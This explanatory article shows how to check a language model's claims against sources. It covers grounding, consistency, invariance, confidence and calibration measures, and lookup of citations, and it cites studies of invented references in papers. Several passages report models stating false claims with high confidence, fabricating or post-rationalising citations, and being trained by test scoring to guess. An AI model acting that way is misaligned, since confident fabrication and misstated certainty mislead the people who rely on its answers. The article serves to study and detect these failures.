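# Checking language model claims against a source: measuring grounding, logical consistency and invariance

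## Claims, sources and the three things to measure

Source checking means comparing each statement a language model writes with documents or records outside the model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making this prediction repeatedly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models can state a falsehood as fluently and assuredly as a fact, so neither the tone of an answer nor the model's own confidence is a good guide to whether the answer is true.

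Suppose someone asks a model about an old bridge and gets this answer (the bridge, the book and its author are all invented):

> The Harwick Bridge cost "a little over £90,000" and opened in the spring of 1931 (Ellis, *Bridges of the Lower Wend*, 1958, p. 42).

The citation makes the sentence look settled, but it leaves five separate questions open.

- Does the source exist? There may be no Ellis and no such book, or the book may end at page 38.
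- Does it contain the quoted words?
- Does it support the claim? Page 42 might read: "The bridge, first priced at a little over £90,000, opened in the spring of 1931." The quotation is then accurate to the letter, and the page still gives no reason to think that the bridge cost that much.
- Is the claim true? Ellis may have got the season wrong.
- Did the model use the source, or did it write the answer first and find a book to go with it?

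A library catalogue can show whether the book exists, and a text search can show whether the words are on page 42. A reader, or a program that can stand in for one, has to judge whether the page supports the claim. Checking whether the claim is true requires evidence from outside that page.

It is harder to establish whether the model used the book. It may have learned the date in training and added the citation to Ellis afterwards, which would make the citation post-rationalised, meaning that it points to a passage the model did not use. Asking the model how it got the date is not much help. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) cites research in which models' explanations of their own reasoning did not reflect the actual mechanism. Whether the model used the book may not matter to a reader who only wants to know when the bridge opened, since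 Ellis supports the date either way, but it does matter to anyone who expects the system to change its answer when a corrected edition comes out.

### Why models write false statements, and what retrieval adds

A language model predicts the next word without checking the result against a record of what happened. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of 64 studies, observe that models learn from internet text that often includes inaccurate or misleading material, and can then produce misinformation themselves. But a model can also go wrong without having read anything false. Sentences about the opening of bridges follow a familiar pattern, and if the training text had little on this bridge, some year in the 1930s will look like a likely continuation whether or not it is right. Knowledge from training also goes out of date.

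In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program uses the user's question to find relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input, usually with an instruction to answer from them. RAG can supply facts that were missing from the training text or have changed since, and a person can inspect the retrieved passages.

Even if the search returns exactly the right documents, the model can still invent a fact, misquote a passage or draw a conclusion that does not follow. That is the stated reason for *Parseltongue*, an open-source language published by the Berlin company sci2sci, in which a model must write down its claims along with quotations that a program can look up. sci2sci's *FAQ* distinguishes retrieval, which gives the model the right documents, from verification, which checks whether the model represented them accurately. In the bridge example,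 retrieval may have worked perfectly, but the model had page 42 and still presented an early estimate as a final cost.

### Claim, source, support and grounding

A *claim* is one statement, small enough to be true or false by itself. The sentence about the bridge contains at least three: the bridge cost a little over £90,000, it opened in 1931, and it opened in the spring. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide that the page supports the date but not the cost. But splitting can remove context a claim needs, and "It opened in the spring" is useless if readers can't tell what "it" is. Sarkar and colleagues warn that the result depends on how finely a text is split and how much context each piece keeps.

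A *source* is a document, database or record outside the model. A checker, which may be a program, another model or a person, compares claims against it. The sources that a check treats as correct are its *ground truth*, though despite the name they can contain errors. Sarkar and colleagues mention that FActScore, a benchmark that scores the individual facts in a model's text, encountered cases where the source was wrong or inconsistent.

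A passage *supports* a claim when a reader who accepts the passage should also accept the claim. One way to test for support is to put "according to" and the name of the source in front of the claim, then check whether the result is a fair report of the passage. "According to Ellis, the bridge opened in the spring of 1931" is a fair report of page 42. "According to Ellis, the bridge cost a little over £90,000" is not a fair report, because Ellis gives that figure only as the first price.

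In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) developed this idea, under the name *attribution to identified sources*, into a procedure for human annotators. They tried it on the output of several models in three kinds of task: answering questions in a conversation, summarising documents, and turning tables into prose. In all three, the output is supposed to rest on a source document, so an unsupported statement is a fault even if it is true. They also had annotators judge a selection of the existing datasets' reference answers, which serve as examples of a good response.

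Whether a source supports a claim depends on what a reader should accept, and counting the words they share is a poor way to judge this. Take the claim "The bridge opened in the spring of 1913." If the correct year is 1931, the claim is wrong by eighteen years, yet it shares seven of its eight words, in the same order, with the correct version. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, designed for translations and summaries, score a text by roughly this kind of overlap. Rahman and colleagues conclude that they do not measure factual correctness, and neither do newer measures that compare meanings instead of exact words, so a false text can still score highly.

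*Grounding* is the degree to which identified sources support a text's claims. It describes the whole text, whereas support describes a single claim. If a model makes ten claims about the bridge and the sources support eight, the text's grounding is eight out of ten by the simplest count.

It is harder to decide how much the reader may add to what the passage says. Sarkar and colleagues gave four commercial systems a short quarterly report from a fictional company, which put total revenue at $847.2 million, and asked what the revenue was. One system repeated the bare figure, another quoted it with a few of the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth paraphrased and took "revenue" to mean total revenue, which may not be what the user meant. A check with only two verdicts passes all four answers. It works even less well when the question is whether the company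 is doing well, because answering requires a definition of "doing well" that the report doesn't supply.

One proposal is for checkers to name the relation between claim and source, such as direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, or support that depends on an assumption. The concern is that a reader who sees the word "supported" will not ask how the source supports the claim. The proposal comes without test results, and one acknowledged difficulty is that almost any inference can be described as needing some unstated premise. Even the step from "the cat sat on the mat" to "an animal sat on the mat" needs the premise that cats are animals. A reasonable rule is to accept common knowledge of that sort and treat any premise that people might dispute as a further claim that needs its own source.

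### Support and truth

*Factual correctness* is whether a claim is true, regardless of what its cited source says. A source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. Suppose that page 42 of Ellis reads as quoted above and contains nothing else about the bridge. Suppose too that the town's records give 14 September 1931 as the opening date and £112,000 as the final cost, and that the bridge has three arches.

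| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by page 42** | "The bridge opened in 1931." | "The bridge opened in the spring." (Ellis has the season wrong.) |
| **Not supported by page 42** | "The bridge has three arches." (The page does not mention arches.) | "The bridge cost a little over £90,000." (The page gives this as an early price.) |

A perfect check against page 42 accepts both claims in the upper row and rejects both in the lower row, so it accepts a false claim about the season and rejects a true one about the arches. Neither result is a checking error, because the checker's job is to compare claims with the page. Catching the error about the season would require a second source, such as the town's records. Rejecting the claim about the arches means only that page 42 doesn't support it, which isn't evidence that it's false.

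"Not supported" also covers both claims the source doesn't address and claims it contradicts. Page 42 doesn't mention arches, but it contradicts the claim that the bridge opened in 1913. Some checking schemes distinguish the two cases. AttrScore, which Sarkar and colleagues describe, has separate labels for claims that go beyond the source and claims that conflict with it. The distinction is useful because missing information is a reason to look for another source, while a contradiction is a reason to suspect the claim.

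The table also helps separate the different meanings that people in this field give to the word "hallucination". Rahman and colleagues use it for text that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect, while sci2sci uses it for any claim that comes without a quotation from a source. The false season is therefore a hallucination for Rahman and colleagues, but it passes for sci2sci, at least until another statement conflicts with it. The claim about the arches is a hallucination only for sci2sci. So when sci2sci says that its product eliminates hallucinations, it is promising that claims are grounded (the rows of the table), not that they are true (the columns). The company doesn't claim to eliminate lies, because a lie can be grounded in facts or present them incompletely, and it puts such deception outside the product's scope.

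### Grounding, logical consistency and invariance

In 2026, the developer of Parseltongue proposed measuring three things together when checking a text against a source: how well the text is grounded, how well its logic holds, and how robust its invariance is. The developer argued that a model's internal states are a poor basis for trust, but that all three can be measured once somebody ties the text to a ground truth. The proposal included no formulas or error rates. Parts of it were not new, since the work on attribution by Rashkin and colleagues preceded it by more than four years.

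Of the three measures, only grounding can reveal fabrication, which is invented content, such as a reference, quotation or fact, that has no source. A model could make up a history of the Harwick Bridge that is entirely consistent, and repeat it unchanged however anyone phrased the question.

A set of claims has *logical consistency* if all of them can be true together. Measuring it can reveal a conflict between claims that each pass when checked one by one. Suppose the model adds that work on the bridge began in March 1928, citing a newspaper, and that construction took five years from start to opening, citing a plaque. Both sources exist and support these claims. Any two of the three claims are compatible, but work that began in March 1928 and lasted five years cannot have ended in the spring of 1931. The conflict doesn't show whether the newspaper, the plaque or Ellis is mistaken, only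 that something is wrong.

*Invariance* means that a result stays the same under changes that should not affect it. Measuring it can reveal that a verdict depends on something other than the evidence. If a checker accepts "the bridge opened in the spring of 1931" and rejects "in the spring of 1931, the bridge opened" against the same page, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, and a single run would not have revealed the error. Parseltongue's developer had a stricter idea in mind, in which a statement counts as true only if it holds under every valid combination of direct observations and their logical consequences. Rewording a claim or reordering the passages is a more modest test that anyone can apply to an existing checker.

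Invariance alone is easy to achieve, because a checker that passes everything never changes its verdict. It should therefore be measured together with *responsiveness*, which means that a result changes when the evidence for it changes. If somebody alters the year on page 42 to 1933 and the checker still accepts an opening in 1931, its verdict does not depend on the year on the page.

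## What a model's own confidence can and cannot show

To measure grounding, someone has to find a source and a checker has to compare the claims with it. A quicker method would be to measure how certain the model is and accept the claims it is certain about. *Internal confidence* is any signal of certainty that comes from the model itself, and researchers obtain it in four main ways.

### Four measures of confidence

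A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are one measure of confidence. If a model assigns "1931" a probability of 0.7 and "1933" a probability of 0.2 after "The Harwick Bridge opened in", that suggests much more confidence in 1931. For a longer answer, a program multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, or averages their logarithms so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. But token probabilities also reflect choices of wording. If a model is equally likely to write "opened in 1931" and "has been open since 1931", the probability is split between the two sentences, so each gets a lower one even though the year is the same.

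*Stated confidence* is simpler to get because the user just asks for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. This works with any chatbot, including those whose makers keep the word probabilities private. But the number is generated text, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect how the request is phrased. A related method, P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of "true" as the next token.

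A program can also ask a model the same question several times and use the agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence. The answers can differ because models normally pick among the likely tokens with some randomness.

The remaining method uses *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers take statements known to be true or false, record the model's activations for each, and train a small classifier, or *truth probe*, to tell the two groups apart. They can then apply the probe to new statements. The method requires access to the activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

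It is also unclear what truth probes detect. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 open models and objected to three common assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale, that human labels match what the model has learned, and that the signal is at the last token of a sentence. The first assumption matters most for fabrication. Some test statements used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned anything about these places, but a two-category probe must label the statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with a third category, "neither", and found a separate signal for it in the activations. They also found that common probes did not transfer reliably to new kinds of statement and in some settings did worse than asking the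 model directly.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about old bridges, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it is calibrated, 54 of the first group and 24 of the second are true. If only 45 and 20 are true, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

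Even the calibrated model makes 22 false claims, and its confidence cannot be used to identify them. A model that assigned 78% confidence to all 100 claims and got 78 right would also be calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which claims to check first.

Confidence helps find errors if true claims tend to get higher confidence than false ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The calibrated model with two levels of confidence scores 0.71, and the one that always assigns 78% confidence scores 0.5. A working check also needs a cut-off, which AUROC doesn't set, and the rates of missed errors and false alarms depend on that cut-off.

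### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* turns agreement among repeated answers into a number. Suppose a program asks a model ten times when the Harwick Bridge opened. It first groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "1931" and "It opened in 1931" go in one group, and "1933" goes in another. This removes the problem with wording. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the program then computes *p* ln *p* for each group, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

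semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

| How ten answers divide | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| Nine and one | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Five and five | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) | 0.69 |
| All different | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

The calculation doesn't use the correct year, so ten answers of "1931" and ten answers of "1913" both score 0, which means complete certainty.

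Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made the method widely known with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Some questions came with background passages, which they withheld because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. They sampled ten answers to each question and weighted the groups by the model's word probabilities. The simple count in the table performed about as well.

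Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. P(True) scored 0.698, entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier on the model's activations scored 0.687. But the grouping step can go wrong. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

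All of those models are now obsolete, but the limit Farquhar and colleagues stated for their method still applies. The method detects what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers, so the model may answer differently on another try. It does not detect errors that a model has learned from false text and repeats every time. Generating the extra answers also uses more energy, according to Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, although Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher it quotes, thinks the method is worth the extra energy.

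### Why training produces confident errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) traces false statements to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a very large body of text. The paper proves that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

The proof compares writing valid statements with sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any model that can write statements can also be used to sort them, since a program can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. When half the statements to be sorted are valid and half are random errors, the error rate in writing is at least twice the error rate in sorting, apart from some correction terms that are often small.

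Birthdays are a clear case because a model can't work them out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once estimates how much the training text has missed, a statistical idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A system could avoid these errors by looking up answers in a fixed database and replying "I don't know" when it found none.

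The second stage, post-training, is supposed to turn the pretrained model into a reliable assistant. But most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so developers who train for high scores on these tests are training models to guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten prominent tests and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and the other gave only partial credit.

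"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so "I don't know" is the better reply. The paper supports this proposal with an argument about incentives, but gives no experiment showing that the new scoring would produce better-behaved models.

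Pretraining gives some reason to take a model's word probabilities seriously. It pushes them towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could fit the training text better by rescaling them. Post-training can undo this. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. A model can therefore sound sure of a claim even when its probabilities, or its answers to a repeated question, would indicate doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Repeating the question would expose that error, but not a falsehood that is common in the training text, since a model learns such a falsehood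 in the same way as a fact.

### How well calibrated recent models are

A model's stated confidence is usually too high, by an amount that depends on the model and the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using a preregistered analysis. The models gave 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, though they were underconfident on easy tests. Confidence falls as questions get harder, but accuracy falls faster, so stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where readers most need it. For example, when the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, they stated 34% confidence on average that the guess was within one year of the truth, but the actual probability was under 10%.

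ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Newer models were not always better: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation. The Brier score also rewards getting more answers right, however, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

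Results for more recent models are mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six companies' models answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. When the folder held only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, so its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under the same conditions and slightly overconfident when the folder also held irrelevant documents.

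With the irrelevant documents included, the six models together stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers. But the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong because of details such as date format, and a provisional rescoring lowered the share to about 50%. Sánchez, who works for Toryx, advises against quoting either number without its scoring method. Wrong answers with high confidence were still common under every scoring method.

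A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Across the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. There were only nine successes, and forecasts of success at a task may behave differently from confidence in a statement of fact. Still, the results show why one should report calibration and ranking separately.

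### Errors that come with high confidence

The ranking fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated such cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's preferred answer to each question, sampled 15 more, and called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 meant the same thing. They tested how well different signals separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of questions.

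| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Truth probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Truth probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition, since an error that never varies has an entropy near zero. The other signals also get worse on these errors, which is more informative. Truth probes hold up best, but they still lose accuracy, especially when the questions differ from those used in training.

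Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), errors that varied across repeated samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. If this pattern holds for today's much larger models, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of their errors.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. On questions where one model made such errors, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, and adding a probe on a second model's activations improved detection. But models from different companies don't fail independently. Sánchez found that their patterns of right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 under the rescoring. This is compatible with the 9.6% figure because two models can give different wrong answers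 to the same question. Still, the correlation makes agreement between models weaker evidence than it would be if they failed independently.

Models also make high-confidence errors on questions they can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them in a different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers were then wrong, and 10% to 40% of the wrong answers were above the confidence cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models and measures of certainty.

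In one comparison by Simhi and colleagues, a model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its wrong answers. The version with further training to follow instructions assigned at least 0.9 to about 20% of its wrong answers. Rejecting answers below a high cut-off therefore won't remove every error. The researchers chose settings that tend to cause errors, so these percentages don't show how often confident errors occur in ordinary use.

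Suppose dozens of web pages have copied the early price of £90,000 for the Harwick Bridge, and none mentions the final cost of £112,000. A model trained on those pages could give the lower figure ten times out of ten, with high word probabilities. Checking the answer against the town's records would reveal the error.

A model's confidence in a claim also can't show whether the cited source supports it. A model may be rightly certain that a bridge opened in 1931 and still cite a book that doesn't give the date.

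### Using confidence alongside sources

A model's confidence is easy to obtain, since word probabilities are a by-product of writing the answer and stated confidence adds only a few tokens. Neither needs a source, so both can be used when no suitable source exists or a search fails to find one. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes this as the attraction of uncertainty-based methods, and repeated wrong answers as their weakness. An editor with time to check 30 of 100 claims would do well to start with those in which the model has least confidence, but to save a few checks for high-confidence claims picked at random, since self-consistent errors will be among the high-confidence claims.

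In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) had two open models answer factual questions. They then checked the answers with 13 confidence-based methods, which use signals from the model, and four source-based methods, which search Wikipedia for evidence. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, the best confidence-based method won seven times and the best source-based method five. This doesn't prove that confidence works better, because picking the best of 13 methods gave that group an advantage over picking the best of four. Individual methods were also unstable. Semantic entropy scored between 0.31 and 0.55, far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues had reported, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the questions, the models and the details of the program.

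Source-based and confidence-based methods made different mistakes. One source-based method accepted a false claim about who composed the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.* when the search found nothing relevant, but rejected it once given a passage naming the real composer. Confidence-based methods sometimes flagged true answers because the model could have phrased them in many ways. When one method was wrong, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same kind. Combining the two kinds gave the best result in 10 of the 12 cases.

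One of those combinations is easy to copy. It searches for evidence first and uses the model's word probabilities only if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim. A system that works this way should tell readers which claims passed on confidence alone, because no source supports them yet.

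## Choosing a source and checking that citations to it are real

Checking a model's figure for the cost of the Harwick Bridge starts with choosing a source. The book the model cited, the town's records, a library catalogue and a web search can be used to answer different questions, and they go out of date in different ways.

| Source | What it can settle | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A supplied document, such as a contract or a scanned book | What the document contains, word for word | The author issues a correction or a new edition |
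| A curated database, such as a company register or a town's bridge records | The facts its keepers record, for the items it covers | The facts change before anyone updates the entry |
| A bibliographic index, such as PubMed (medicine) or Crossref (publishers' own records) | Whether a publication exists, and who published it, where and when | New publications come out before the index has entries for them |
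| The open web | Little by itself, though it holds evidence on almost any subject | Pages move, change or disappear without notice |

If a user uploads a report and asks about its contents, the report is the only source that matters. For a question about the world, the best source is usually the one closest to the event. The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* includes chatbot instructions that rank a court filing or research paper above news coverage of it, and the earliest credible version of a quotation above later repetitions. The town's accounts therefore outrank a newspaper. Dozens of web pages that copied the early price of £90,000 from one another count as one source.

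### Keeping a dated copy

If a web page is edited after a checker accepts a claim against it, nobody can later tell whether the checker made a mistake or the page changed. To avoid this, the checker should save the text it read and the date, and give a dated verdict, such as "the page supported this claim on 2 March 2026". For a database, it should save the query and the record returned. Failed searches need dates too, because an index with no entry in March may have one in April.

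Sources on the web often disappear. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. They also cite a 2014 study of legal writing, which found that more than 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the cited material. Some such links still open but lead to different text, so a test for dead links would miss them. Perma.cc, a service proposed in the 2014 study, keeps a copy of the page an author cites.

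### Looking up a reference

The model in the bridge example cited Ellis, *Bridges of the Lower Wend*, 1958. Checking whether that book exists takes up to four steps.

1. Search a bibliographic index for the title.
2. Compare the closest result with the reference, allowing for small differences.
3. If nothing is close enough, correct obvious errors in the reference and search a second index.
4. Have a person examine the near matches and whatever remains unmatched.

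The comparison has to allow for differences because real references drop subtitles, change punctuation and contain typing errors. Programs therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores similarity and accepts any result above a cut-off. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, uses this formula:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A score of 80 or more is a confirmed match, and 65 to 79 is a probable one. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, compare only the titles at this step. They require a similarity of at least 0.90, calculated as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both titles.

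The choice of formula matters. Suppose the search for Ellis's book turns up one of these two entries:

| Entry in the index | Naser's score (needs 80) | Topaz and colleagues' similarity (needs 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis, *Bridges of the Lower Wend: A Survey*, 1958 (the right book) | 83, accepted | 0.85, rejected |
| Ellis, *Bridges of the Upper Wend*, 1958 (a different book) | 80, accepted | 0.88, rejected |

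One rule accepts the wrong book and the other rejects the right one. The letter-by-letter measure ranks the wrong book above the right one, so moving its cut-off would not help. The procedure therefore ends with a manual check. Topaz and colleagues reviewed by hand every candidate that passed their cut-off, to exclude near matches to a different paper.

Cleaning up unmatched references and searching again recovers many real ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from scientific papers in an index built from two large databases, and matched 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove entries that were unlikely to be academic works, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. Correcting titles that software had misread cut it to 1.54%. They searched for the rest in Google Scholar, which covers more publications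 than most indexes.

Many references also carry an identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher gives an article. A checker should confirm that the identifier and the title lead to the same work. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. The title and number both exist, so a program that looks them up separately would pass them.

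### Why a missing entry is not proof

A reference that no index contains may still be real. Naser had a language model with web search look for 75 references that had failed the lookup in three indexes, and it found eight. The model could have made mistakes, but the result is consistent with known gaps in indexes. Zhao and colleagues warn that their method can miss small publications and papers with a lot of mathematics, and that it works poorly in fields whose references omit titles.

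A lookup can also fail for papers in well-known journals. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a retrieval tool on real papers from ten medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The tool returned a valid record for only 49.4% of them, largely because it could not get past publishers' paywalls. Lookups are also less reliable for very recent papers. With web search, GPT-5 got 59.7% of the bibliographic details right for AI papers from 2025 but only 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, before either group was published, so Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the drop to search services that did not yet cover the newer papers.

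When a search fails to find a reference, the chance that the reference is invented depends on how common invented references are. Suppose a search finds 98% of real references and never matches an invented one. In a list of 1,000 references with five invented, it will miss those five and about 20 real ones, so only one in five of the unmatched references is invented. If 400 of the 1,000 are invented, it will miss those 400 and 12 real ones, so 97% of the unmatched references are invented. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against a reference in a carefully edited article and strong evidence against one that a model has produced from memory.

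A missing entry may also come from a person's mistake. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, to continue a prosecution. The written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. By the time the High Court heard a challenge to the decision in October 2026, both sides agreed that no such case existed. The prosecutor who compiled the record said she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. The court did not explain how the wrong citation came about, so its judgment does not show that AI produced it.

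The judges called the episode "unsatisfactory" but held that it did not affect the outcome, which depended on whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, whichever case the prosecutor had attributed them to. Several of the principles were uncontroversial, even though the citation was false. Naming a real case did not settle the matter either, since the claimant argued that the principles were not in *R v JTB*. A lookup would have revealed the problem before the hearing, provided that it used more than the name. English courts give many anonymised criminal cases names like *R v J*, so a search also needs the year and the court's own reference number.

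### Invented references in published papers

Zhao and colleagues measured how the share of unmatched references in a set of 111 million changed over time. They didn't try to identify which references were invented, because a failed search proves little about a single reference. Some real references were already impossible to find before language models existed, so the unmatched share up to late 2022 estimates the method's error rate, and the rise since then estimates the share of invented references. If 1% of references went unmatched before and 1.4% do now, an estimated 0.4% are invented.

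The references came from 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 onwards, in four collections. By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% in arXiv, which holds preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) in physics, mathematics and computing. It was 0.21% in bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds journal articles. SSRN, a collection of working papers in social science and law, had the highest share, at 1.91%. If the trend up to August held for the rest of the year, the four collections gained roughly 150,000 invented references in 2025. The unrounded figure is 146,932, but it is a projection from an estimated excess, so it is less precise than it looks.

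A change in what researchers cite could also raise the unmatched share, so the link to language models needs separate evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and that the same held for individual papers. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest it began then because tools that search for literature and write citations automatically had arrived.

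Most invented references appear among real ones in papers that otherwise look normal, so an editor can't find them by looking for obviously bad papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

Existing safeguards miss most invented references. arXiv's moderators screen papers before posting them, and the papers they reject have several times as many invented references as those they accept. But moderators do not set out to audit reference lists, and an estimated 78.8% of invented references get past them. Peer review stops an even smaller share. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

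An invented reference can start to pass a Google Scholar search once it is in print, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Their procedure accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so it would miss an invention that several authors have copied, and the true total may be higher than their estimate. A checker should look for a record from a publisher or library, or for the work itself, and should not count an entry that exists only because other papers cite the title.

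### References straight from a model

Published papers contain relatively few invented references, because people choose most references themselves and check some of the rest. To measure what models produce without human intervention, Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply it without web search.

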